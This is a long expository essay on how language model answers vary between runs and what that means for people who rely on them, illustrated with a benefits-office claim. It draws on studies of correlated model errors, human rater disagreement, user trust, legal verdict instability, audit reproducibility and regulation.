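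Separate questions do not guarantee separate errors, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If $k$ forecasts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. For these three models, that is about 1.2. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5. The contrast may be partly an artefact, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from earlier research. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

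*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them. A user who asks models from two companies may therefore not get an independent second opinion.

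*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors and partly because it gave weak models as much influence as strong ones. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a user without the answer key could not have known which one.

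When two models are compared on one answer each, randomness in either answer can affect the result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead samples five answers from each of two models and compares all 25 pairs. It divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. If one model gives a particular wrong answer in three of its five runs, the other gives it in two, and all other runs are correct, the result is 6 out of 19, or 32%. A user who asked each model once could have seen both answer correctly, both give the same wrong answer, or only one answer correctly.

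Disagreement between models is useful because it shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the question is ambiguous. It gives a caseworker a reason to check the rules, whereas agreement is a much weaker reason to skip that check.

### How inconsistent people are

Professionals who assess benefit claims also disagree, sometimes by a wide margin. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, studied real applicants for disability benefits in Switzerland. Four psychiatrists independently rated each applicant's remaining capacity for work from 0% to 100%. One interviewed the applicant, and the other three watched a video of the interview.

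In the first study, with 30 applicants, 61.6% of the paired ratings were within 25 percentage points of each other. In the second, with 40 applicants and more intensive training for the psychiatrists, 73.6% were. The 25-point limit was generous, because in an earlier survey three-quarters of psychiatrists and other medical experts considered any larger difference unacceptable, and many lawyers, judges and insurers wanted a lower limit.

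*The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up analysis, describes an older study in which 23 psychiatrists received identical information about a hypothetical claimant with depression. Eight found no impairment, ten found partial impairment and four found no capacity for work (the source doesn't account for the remaining one). If any impairment qualified the claimant for benefits, two of these 22 psychiatrists chosen at random would reach different decisions 48% of the time, slightly more than the 42% for two runs of the model on the caseworker's claim.

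People are usually more consistent with their own earlier judgments. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that two prints did not. Most changes were to "inconclusive", and the variation was concentrated in particular pairs of prints.

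Pathologists also sometimes classify the same sample differently on a second reading. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists classified the same lung cancer samples on two successive days by the level of a protein. They repeated their classification 95.9% of the time with one threshold and 91.4% with another, though they may have remembered some samples from the day before. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier figures for breast biopsies read six months apart, with 92% agreement for invasive cancer but only 53% for benign tissue with atypical cells.

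A second look by the same person may also catch more errors than a second run of the same model. Fingerprint examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match repeated the error only 30% of the time, while the larger Llama model in the multiple-choice test repeated about 95% of its errors. This gap isn't a general measure, because the tasks are very different and the examiners could change a wrong answer to "inconclusive". But it is a reason to doubt that asking again is as good a safeguard with a model as it is with a person.

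### Which comparison is fair

An AI judge's scores can vary because its outputs are sampled. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of models that rate recordings of voice assistants, argues that an automated judge is inherently more consistent than a human panel because it has no fatigue, moods or drifting standards. Two of the study's human raters gave average scores of 3.74 and 4.85 for speech clarity. But the models ran at a temperature of 1, so researchers would have to measure whether their scores varied less than the human raters' scores.

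A fair comparison of the model's consistency with people's needs the same cases, the same information and the same choice of answers. The 58% agreement between two runs on the caseworker's claim isn't directly comparable to the examiners' 90%, because the 58% is for one finely balanced claim and the 90% is an average over easy and difficult prints. On the most difficult category of breast biopsy, pathologists agreed with themselves about as often as the model does on this claim.

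Identical claims usually go to different caseworkers, so an office should compare the variation between a model's runs with the disagreement between caseworkers, not with one caseworker's consistency over time. Comparing the office's final decisions with and without the model is better still, because people rarely follow a model every time.

If a share $h$ of caseworkers would approve the claim unaided, the model answers "eligible" with probability $p$, and caseworkers follow it with probability $r$, the chance of approval is

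$$a = rp + (1-r)h$$

Two identical claims get different decisions with probability $2a(1-a)$. The table's figures are for 80% reliance, with a different caseworker and a new model run for each claim.

| Caseworkers who would approve unaided | Claims end differently without a model | With a model that splits 70 to 30 | With a model that splits 95 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 24% |
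| 70% | 42% | 42% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 38% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 36% | 8% |

The variable model reduces total variation only where caseworkers are more evenly split than the model's answers are. Where 90% of caseworkers agree, it more than doubles the chance of unequal treatment. Even a very consistent model may not help if most caseworkers would decide the other way, as the first row shows, because some caseworkers follow the model and others don't. To judge the effect, an office therefore needs to know both how consistent the model is and how much its staff disagree on the same claims.

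Giving everyone the same advice has a stronger effect. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some participants then saw a statistical model's estimates, which were the same for everyone who saw them. These participants changed 67% of their own estimates, compared with 29% for those who only reviewed their answers, and their estimates became more consistent and more accurate.

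Running a language model afresh for each claim does not give this benefit. If caseworkers are evenly split in their own judgments and follow the model 80% of the time, two identical claims get different decisions 45% of the time with a new run for each claim, but only 18% of the time when all the caseworkers see one saved answer. However, the saved answer is still a single draw, with a 30% chance of being "not eligible", in which case the office would refuse 90% of these claimants.

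## Experiments on how people react to varying answers

The calculations so far assume that the caseworker relies on the model equally, whatever it outputs. But someone who notices that a model's answers vary may rely on it less. Researchers have tested this by showing people several answers to one question, a single answer that contradicts itself, or a single answer marked as uncertain.

In the benefits office, the caseworker might see ten replies, seven concluding "eligible" and three "not eligible". The caseworker might instead see one reply that concludes "eligible" but mentions savings above the legal limit, or a reply with a bar beside it showing 30% uncertainty. Only the set of ten shows how much the model's conclusions vary between runs. A reply can contradict itself even if every run reaches the same conclusion, and a model whose conclusions split 70 to 30 can still give a coherent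 reply every time. What the bar means depends on how the software calculates it.

It also matters which answers people stop following. In a yes-or-no test where half of the model's answers are correct, a person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is how often the person agrees with the model's correct answers, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often they agree with its wrong ones. If both are 80%, the person's accuracy is 50%. If the person becomes more sceptical and both fall to 60%, their accuracy is still 50%. If only agreement with wrong answers falls from 80% to 60%, their accuracy rises to 60%. A drop in agreement therefore doesn't show by itself that people are using the model better.

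### Several answers side by side

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, first looked at how ChatGPT's replies differ. They compared 60 pairs of replies, which they got by repeating a question, rewording it or asking whether the first answer was correct. The most common difference was in wording alone. Some pairs differed in the amount or content of the supporting detail, and some in the main answer.

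The researchers then tested the last case on 252 people, using the question "Which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science?" They sent it to ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one passage with the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and one with Germany. They edited the supporting details to match each country and paraphrased both passages. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages, and took a short test on them. The researchers divided participants into 14 groups of 18 to cover every combination and order of passages.

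When all the passages gave the same answer, 54 of the 57 participants who had started with a different one switched to it. Wrong passages were about as persuasive as correct ones, and 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up after reading only wrong passages.

When three passages split two to one, fewer people adopted the majority answer. Among those who had started with a different answer, 27 of 38 (71%) switched to the majority answer when it was correct, and 11 of 16 (69%) switched when it was wrong. The disagreement apparently did not make people better at telling which answer was right, though a group of 16 is too small to rule out a moderate difference. Some participants may also have reported the passages' answer without believing it, because the question was part of a reading test.

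When the passages disagreed, participants rated the model's ability slightly lower, by about 0.16 standard deviations after adjustment for other factors. The passages differed because the researchers had run the model several times, but some participants thought it had retrieved wrong information or become confused by conflicting material.

Lee and colleagues also report that, among people who read two passages, disagreement between the passages improved scores on the short comprehension test. The evidence for this is weak, because average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed, and the benefit appeared only in a regression that adjusted for the share of correct passages and other factors. The passages agree when that share is 0% or 100% and disagree when it is anything in between, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of reading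 a mixture of right and wrong text.

A simulation in the same paper raises another doubt, about whether disagreements between passages explain the advantage of reading two instead of one. The researchers resampled their data to imitate models of different accuracy, and the advantage grew as accuracy rose. But two passages disagree less often as accuracy rises, from 50% of the time when the model is right in half of its runs to 4% when it is right in 98%. The advantage must therefore come mostly from something else, perhaps from reading the same answer twice.

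Showing three passages gave no such advantage, and in the simulation it lowered scores at almost every level of accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that people skimmed the longer material and followed the majority. One participant was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Counting passages as votes is a form of correlation neglect, because the same model produced all three.

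The order of the passages also mattered, as participants did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong. If an office showed a caseworker several runs in the order the model produced them, chance would decide both which answers the caseworker saw and which came first.

### How people interpret the variety

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) asked nineteen people at Harvard University, almost all of them graduate students, to each consider one question with three different displays. One display showed a single GPT-4 reply, another showed ten, and the third showed ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the model and how human-like it seemed.

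Questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the displays. With 19 participants, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two displays only if that difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one on perceived ability in the Nobel experiment. Participants also had little tendency to see machines as human-like to begin with, so the ten replies could not have reduced that tendency much.

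In interviews, several participants said they checked the ten replies against each other and were reassured when the replies agreed. One of the people who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said they would not even check Google if the main answer were always the same. Another took the agreement as a sign that the model might be drawing on a reliable source or database. The same reasoning would lead them to trust a model that repeated the same mistake ten times.

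Participants' reactions varied more when the answers disagreed. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about" and said a single reply would have been easier to trust. Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, took the differing answers as evidence that the model knew a lot, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Two participants thought the variety made the model seem more human. One of them pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would also give different answers.

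That participant also trusted a larger set of replies more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". In a benefits office, a caseworker with this attitude who wanted to refuse the claim could pick one of the three "not eligible" replies, which would have the same effect as rerunning the model until it gave the answer they wanted.

The logic puzzle also shows how cross-checking can fail. The task is to work out which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Olive's sibling is a sister, and the other two girls have brothers, so the answer must be Clarissa. Of the ten replies that the paper reproduces, eight begin by naming Keira, and two of those eight later say that Clarissa has an elder brother. A reader who went by the most common opening answer would have chosen the wrong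 girl. Swoopes and colleagues warn against treating consistency as a substitute for accuracy, since a model may produce the wrong answer more often than the right one.

People who had asked for advice on work-life balance were more comfortable with variety, although one complained about conflicting suggestions. Reactions to the logic puzzle are probably a better guide to how a caseworker would respond, because "eligible" and "not eligible" cannot both be right, whereas several pieces of advice can all be good.

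### Contradictions within one answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an inconsistency as a set of statements that cannot all be true. In the paper's main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply to each question from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The replies included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

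The researchers had generated the explanations with ChatGPT, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, but concluded that more than two-thirds of the continent's population lives in Brazil.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A consistent explanation therefore made wrong answers more convincing, and a contradiction cancelled this effect.

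In this experiment, people rejected more wrong answers when they saw a contradiction. But none of the explanations for correct answers contained one, so the results cannot show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject more correct answers. The three contradictory explanations also came from just three questions, whose wrong answers may have been more or less believable than those for the other questions.

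Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, added contradictory explanations for correct answers. They recruited 604 people who used language models no more than about twice a week and gave each eight questions from the same collection. Each participant saw two replies of each of four kinds: correct and consistent, correct and contradictory, wrong and consistent, and wrong and contradictory.

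| | Consistent explanation | Contradictory explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model's answer | 85% | 62% |
| Answered correctly | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Participants evidently noticed the contradictions, because they took longer, had more questions and were less confident, but they were no more accurate. The formula given earlier implies that they relied less on the model whether it was right or wrong. Agreement fell by about 23 percentage points in both cases, from roughly 80% to 57% for correct answers and from 90% to 67% for wrong ones.

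The choice of questions probably contributed to this result. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so participants who ignored Theta often fell back on a misleading intuition. Suppose a model is right half the time, and someone follows it in 80% of cases and uses their own judgment in the rest. If that judgment is right 40% of the time, reducing reliance to 50% lowers overall accuracy from 48% to 45%. If it is right 70% of the time, the same reduction raises accuracy from 54% to 60%. An experienced caseworker should be closer to the second example than the people in these experiments were.

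Participants also had little opportunity to resolve a contradiction. They could write a follow-up question but never saw a reply, and Chen and colleagues gave them no sources. By contrast, a caseworker who spots a savings figure above the limit can open the claimant's file to check it.

Links to sources had a more selective effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When replies had no explanation, links raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 52.6%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Readers who notice a contradiction learn only that something in the reply is wrong, and a source can help them find out what.

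Some of the contradictory replies that Chen and colleagues used also contain tentative wording, such as "it might be that" or "supposedly", so participants may have reacted partly to the hesitant tone. The Brazil example avoids this problem because both of its conflicting statements are firm, but readers have to do some arithmetic to notice the conflict.

This research mainly examined how descriptions of language models affect what people believe about them. Before the questions, some participants watched a video under five minutes long that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not change overall agreement with Theta. But people who watched the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, reacted more strongly to contradictions. Their agreement fell from 87% with consistent explanations to 57% with contradictory ones. The video seems to have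 made them more alert, but this would not have improved their decisions if they became equally more sceptical of right and wrong answers.

Answering the questions also seems to have lowered some participants' opinion of language models. Those who had watched the tool or companion video gave models lower ratings for abilities such as reasoning and knowing things if they had already worked with Theta's replies. This is only weak support for the similar finding in the Nobel experiment, because the difference did not appear when the researchers analysed all the participants together, and because the replies were often wrong as well as contradictory.

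### Displays and phrases that signal uncertainty

Software can also warn users directly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. None of the participants worked in medicine, but they could open links in the replies or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty signal, and the other three each saw a different kind.

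One of these groups saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole reply. Another saw a diagram that split the reply into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw each word shaded in red, with a darker shade for words that had been less probable when the model generated them.

| Uncertainty signal | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
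|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Score for the whole reply | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading for each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The shading was the only signal that significantly affected agreement with the model. It raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, although one would normally expect a warning to make people more cautious. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both correct and wrong answers, so participants' accuracy hardly changed. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

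The experiment does not establish why shading had this effect. Readers may have taken the many unshaded words as a sign of reliability. If so, they may have misunderstood what the shading measures, because the probability of each word depends on the text before it. Suppose the model draws "not eligible" when the odds favour "eligible" by 70 to 30. The software might shade that conclusion, but the reasons that follow could all be highly probable once the model has written it. The caseworker would then see one shaded phrase in a long reply that otherwise looks certain.

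The argument diagram led participants to check the answers less but did not change agreement. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They also reported relying on the model more often, and their confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram helped people judge the reply without outside help. Participants who saw it searched on 34% of the questions that the model got wrong but only 16% of those it got right, so some of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary. But a diagram built from the model's text cannot add a fact that the model lacks. In a benefits office, for example, it could clearly lay out an argument based on an outdated rule and give the caseworker no reason to look up the current one.

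The three signals differed in source and visual design as well as level of detail, so the experiment cannot show which of these features caused the different reactions. The model supplied its own scores for the bar and the diagram, whereas the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers accepted these differences because each level of detail calls for its own method in practice. They also kept scores that were too confident, as scores in real systems often are, which may be one reason the signals did not improve accuracy.

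None of the signals came from counting how often repeated runs agreed, so the results don't show how a caseworker would react to being told that seven of ten runs gave the answer "eligible". That message would be easier to understand than a shaded word, but the caseworker could still mistake the 70% for the probability that the claimant qualifies.

The wording of a reply can also signal uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Kim and other researchers (2024), which found that the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on the model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The effect of such phrases on reliance when the model is right matters just as much, for the same reason as with contradictions. When a model generates such a phrase itself, the phrase is sampled like the rest of the text, so it may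 appear in one run and not the next.

### When the same person asks again

Participants in these controlled experiments could not run the model again, whereas someone using a chatbot at work can and may get a different answer. Kim and colleagues observed this in a preliminary study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then worked on the same questions again, with suggested follow-up requests such as asking for sources or challenging the previous answer.

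In the first round, ChatGPT's first reply was correct in 34 of the 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants submitted the wrong answer in nine of those. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer during a conversation, either by chance or in response to what the participant had written.

Asking ChatGPT again changed people's confidence much more often than their decisions. Between the two rounds, confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight, but the submitted answer changed in only three of 47, each time from wrong to right. In two of those three, ChatGPT had given the wrong answer in the first round and the correct one in the second. Participants said they became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer and less confident when it changed its answer.

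Noticing a change in ChatGPT's answers could prompt people to investigate. One participant had to say whether Tesla presented its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates led to opposite answers. The participant asked three more questions to check individual facts and reached the correct answer.

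Across both rounds, participants submitted a correct answer in 11 tasks where ChatGPT had given a wrong one. They had checked sources in seven of these tasks. In the other four, ChatGPT provided no sources, and participants used other methods, such as asking about the same information repeatedly.

These numbers are too small to show how often repeating a question helps, and participants chose when to do it. The follow-up requests also make it hard to isolate the effect of chance. If ChatGPT changes its answer after "I think you are wrong. Try again", the cause could be the random draw or the objection. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give people fresh runs of an identical request and record when they chose to stop.

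## Accountability for outcomes that depend on chance

Suppose the benefits office refuses the claim after the model outputs "not eligible". The claimant complains, a supervisor resubmits the same facts, and this time the model outputs "eligible". The office then has to account for a decision that might have been different on another run.

The complaint raises four questions: whether the office can reproduce the model's output, whether it can justify the refusal, who is accountable for the refusal, and whether the office wronged the claimant by letting chance affect the result. These need separate answers. An office might reproduce the output perfectly and still have no good reason for the refusal, and a refusal that follows from the rules can be sound even if nobody can reproduce the text that led to it.

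### Legal verdicts that change between runs

Courts do not accept chance as a way of deciding cases. Virginia judge James Shull settled a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) mention his case in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* and ask whether language models bring a similar element of chance to legal work.

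Researchers took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which two judges had outvoted a third. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to disguise the case. The researchers then asked three models which side should win, repeating each question 20 times at a temperature of zero.

| Model | Questions on which the verdict changed | Verdicts that matched the court's |
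|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column counts a question as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed. A question on which a model gives its less common verdict in only 5% of runs therefore has a 64% chance of being counted as unstable. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions were close to unanimous, so the column does not mean that half of Gemini's verdicts were as random as a coin toss.

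A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question, and found no unsound analysis. The verdicts differed because the answers gave the arguments different weight. In one question, about a restriction on commercial speech, the verdict depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary. The models answered yes in some runs and no in others.

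This is less strange in law than in arithmetic. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, an article that warns lawyers against relying on language models, points out that many legal questions have more than one possible answer. The judges in these cases had disagreed too. Two judges picked at random from a panel that split two to one will disagree two-thirds of the time. But the researchers chose these cases because the judges disagreed, so we can infer little from the rates in the table about routine legal questions.

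The three models are now old, and current ones may well behave differently on the same questions. But newer models still change their verdicts on a related task, judging whether documents meet a regulatory requirement. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two online services, by sending the same 70 requests five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed their verdict on at least one request. Within a single day, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's own service, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 11 through Anthropic's.

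Eight of the 14 combinations did not accept a temperature setting of zero, so ordinary sampling may explain much of their variation. Suzuki also works for a company that sells a deterministic alternative and so has an interest in the result. But the test is simple, and an office could repeat it on its own requests.

### A judge who asked thirty times

Judge Newsom, a US appeals judge, encountered this problem in *United States v. Deleon*. The defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the trial court lengthened his sentence because it found that he had "physically restrained" a victim. In a concurring opinion, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) worked out the phrase's ordinary meaning from dictionary definitions of its two words. Newsom, who knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, also asked chatbots.

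He put the same question to Claude twice in the same conversation and got slightly different answers, which he admits "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". The first exchange might have influenced the second answer. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat each time. The 30 answers varied in length, structure and examples, but in his reading they all required tangible force, applied by the body or an object, so pointing a gun would not be enough. He still voted to uphold the sentence because the court's earlier decisions required it, so the chatbots did not affect the outcome.

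Newsom gives two reasons for no longer worrying about the variation. First, companies set their chatbots to vary by default because most users want some variety. Second, people in the street would also differ slightly in how they explained the phrase, but their answers would share a common core, which he takes to be the ordinary meaning. On this view, some variation makes a model a better guide to how people speak.

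That reasoning suits a question about meaning, where different wordings can all be right, but not a split between "eligible" and "not eligible". Newsom asked models only what a phrase means, and he notes that other researchers asked them to apply a phrase to the facts and reach a decision. Even for meanings, the comparison with a survey is loose, because the spread of a model's answers depends partly on its temperature, which is unrelated to how much speakers differ.

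His record-keeping is harder to fault. An appendix to the opinion reproduces the question, the answers and the date, and he identifies the model versions he used. Anyone who doubts that the answers share a common core can read them, even if the companies have since withdrawn those models.

### What an auditor can try to reproduce

An auditor who asks whether a decision is "reproducible" could mean several things. Han (2026) separates these meanings in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a study of AI agents in finance, and each meaning requires different records.

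| What the auditor tries to do | What has to match | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the outcome now | The answers in repeated runs of today's system | The exact request |
| Recover the past outcome | Today's answer and the answer on file | The original answer and, for a fair test, the original model, settings and data |
| Reconstruct the past process | The facts, rules and steps that mattered at the time | The documents retrieved, tool results, intermediate outputs and thresholds then in force |
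| Repeat the process now | The steps that matter in repeated runs of today's system | A full record of each new run |
| Match the exact text | Every character, including intermediate text | Complete transcripts and, to regenerate a past text, the same software, hardware and settings |

For the first row, Han uses the share of runs that give the most common answer. The second row ideally compares today's answer with the recorded one, but in experiments with language models, Han compared the most common answer now with the most common answer at the start.

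That substitute would not detect this claimant's problem. The model's most common answer was "eligible" on the day of the refusal and still is, so the claim would count as perfectly reproduced even though the file contains a refusal. Each new run has only a 30% chance of matching the answer on file. An office investigating a complaint should therefore compare new runs with the answer it recorded, not with the model's usual answer.

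Han ran 32 invented financial cases on four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. In every case, the second release's most common decision matched the first release's. The third and fourth releases each matched it in only 29 cases, and the cases that changed were different for each release. A bank that tracked only the average would not know which past decisions to check.

Rerunning a system may not reproduce a past decision, even if the system has no randomness. Han fitted a conventional credit-scoring formula twice, the second time with more data. Each version always gives the same applicant the same score, and the two were almost equally good at ranking applicants. Yet 23 of 1,937 applicants got a different decision from the second version. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 threshold for denial, so a denial became a referral. If the lender had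 kept only the second version, it could not have reproduced the denial by rerunning the application.

The process can also vary when the outcome does not. Han ran a chain of ten agents repeatedly at default settings, and the text of their work differed between runs in all 32 cases. The final decision differed in 25 of those cases and stayed the same in the other seven.

It is harder to establish whether the differences in the text mattered. Han treated two versions of a step as equivalent if they contained the same numbers and mentioned the same possible actions. A single call to the model passed this test in 25% of cases, and the multi-agent chains never passed. The test is crude because it does not check whether a number refers to income or debt. A longer chain also has more steps at which to fail, so the method partly explains why no chain passed.

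A high reproducibility score can also be worthless if the system gives every case the same answer. Han repeatedly gave 32 real credit applications to a small model at zero temperature. The model produced identical records every time, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the earlier scoring formula had denied. Han therefore also measures whether a system gives different answers to different cases.

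### Why a rerun cannot show what the caseworker read

When the supervisor reruns the claim, the model has a 70% chance of returning "eligible" whichever answer the caseworker saw. If the odds are known and have not changed, getting "eligible" on the rerun is no evidence of which answer the caseworker saw, so it does not suggest that the caseworker misread or misreported it.

Only a record made at the time can show what the software told the caseworker. It has to include the full text displayed, because the reasons matter as much as the verdict. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of 70 requests within a day but cited different passages on 23. An office that stored only the words "not eligible" would have lost the cited passages, which the caseworker was supposed to check. The record should also include any runs the caseworker discarded, so that an auditor can see whether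 the caseworker kept rerunning the model until it rejected the request.

Han's list of what to keep is longer for an agent. It includes the exact results that tools returned, the temperature and seed, the messages between agents, the thresholds in force, and a copy of the model if the organisation runs its own. An office can save its own inputs and outputs, but it depends on the provider to preserve a model that belongs to another company. If the provider won't preserve the old version, Han thinks the office should either run its own model or give the agent less authority.

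Suzuki regards a stored output as weaker evidence than one the office can regenerate. A stored copy records what the system produced, but it cannot show that the approved system still produces it or which other assessments a software update would change. Suzuki built a document-checking system designed so that its assessments could be regenerated. It reproduced all 776 exactly after interruptions, in a different order, and on another machine with the same type of graphics processor. On a different type of processor, 34 verdicts changed.

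Regenerating assessments is useful for checking the effects of an update, because any difference must come from the update. For a complaint about one refusal, I think it is wrong to call the stored copy weaker, because it is the text the caseworker read. A regenerated text is evidence of what they read only if nothing relevant has changed since. The stored copy also lasts longer. EU rules require manufacturers to keep technical documents for at least ten years, or 15 for implants, and Suzuki accepts that once a type of processor is no longer available, only the stored outputs remain.

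### What regulators ask for

Suzuki recommends identical output from identical input as an engineering standard, but states that regulations do not require it and that it would not be enough to validate a system. The rules that Suzuki reviews mostly require organisations to keep results that someone else can check.

| Rule or paper | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Event logs and consistent performance for high-risk systems | Law, with these duties postponed |
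| US rules on electronic records for medical products | Audit trails and reliable, consistent performance | In force, with some discretion in enforcement |
| EU draft annex on AI in medicine manufacturing | Deterministic output, with language models excluded from critical uses | Consultation draft |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paper on generative AI in devices, 2026 | Evaluation of reproducibility across repeated runs, among other properties | Discussion paper |
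| Paper on the same subject by Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, 2026 | Evaluation of reproducibility across repeated runs, among other properties | Draft |

Only the draft annex on manufacturing comes close to requiring identical outputs, and the group drafting it has since discussed allowing generative models depending on risk. The belief that regulators require identical outputs may come partly from a 2019 FDA discussion paper, which defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input. That definition doesn't require every algorithm to be locked. The two papers from 2026 treat reproducibility as something to measure, which would make little sense if any variation disqualified a device.

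The AI Act's wording leaves room for variation too. It requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". A system can be consistently accurate while its individual answers change. In the server tests described earlier, load changed some of one model's answers but barely affected its average accuracy. A regulator who looked at the average would probably call that consistent, though a claimant whose answer changed might disagree.

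The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to disregard or override an output. A caseworker who sees one answer can do this but has no reason to, because nothing on the screen shows that another run might have given a different answer. Logs don't help at that moment, since people usually read them after something has gone wrong.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to medical devices that need an outside assessment.

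In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out that April 2026 guidance for American banks leaves generative and agentic AI outside the usual rules on model risk. A bank that declines a loan must still explain why, as Han notes. It therefore has to account for the result without an agreed standard for the system that produced it.

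### Whether the reasons justify the result

The refusal is justified if the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit and the caseworker has checked the figure. This holds even if the model would have answered "eligible" on most other runs, because those answers would have been mistakes.

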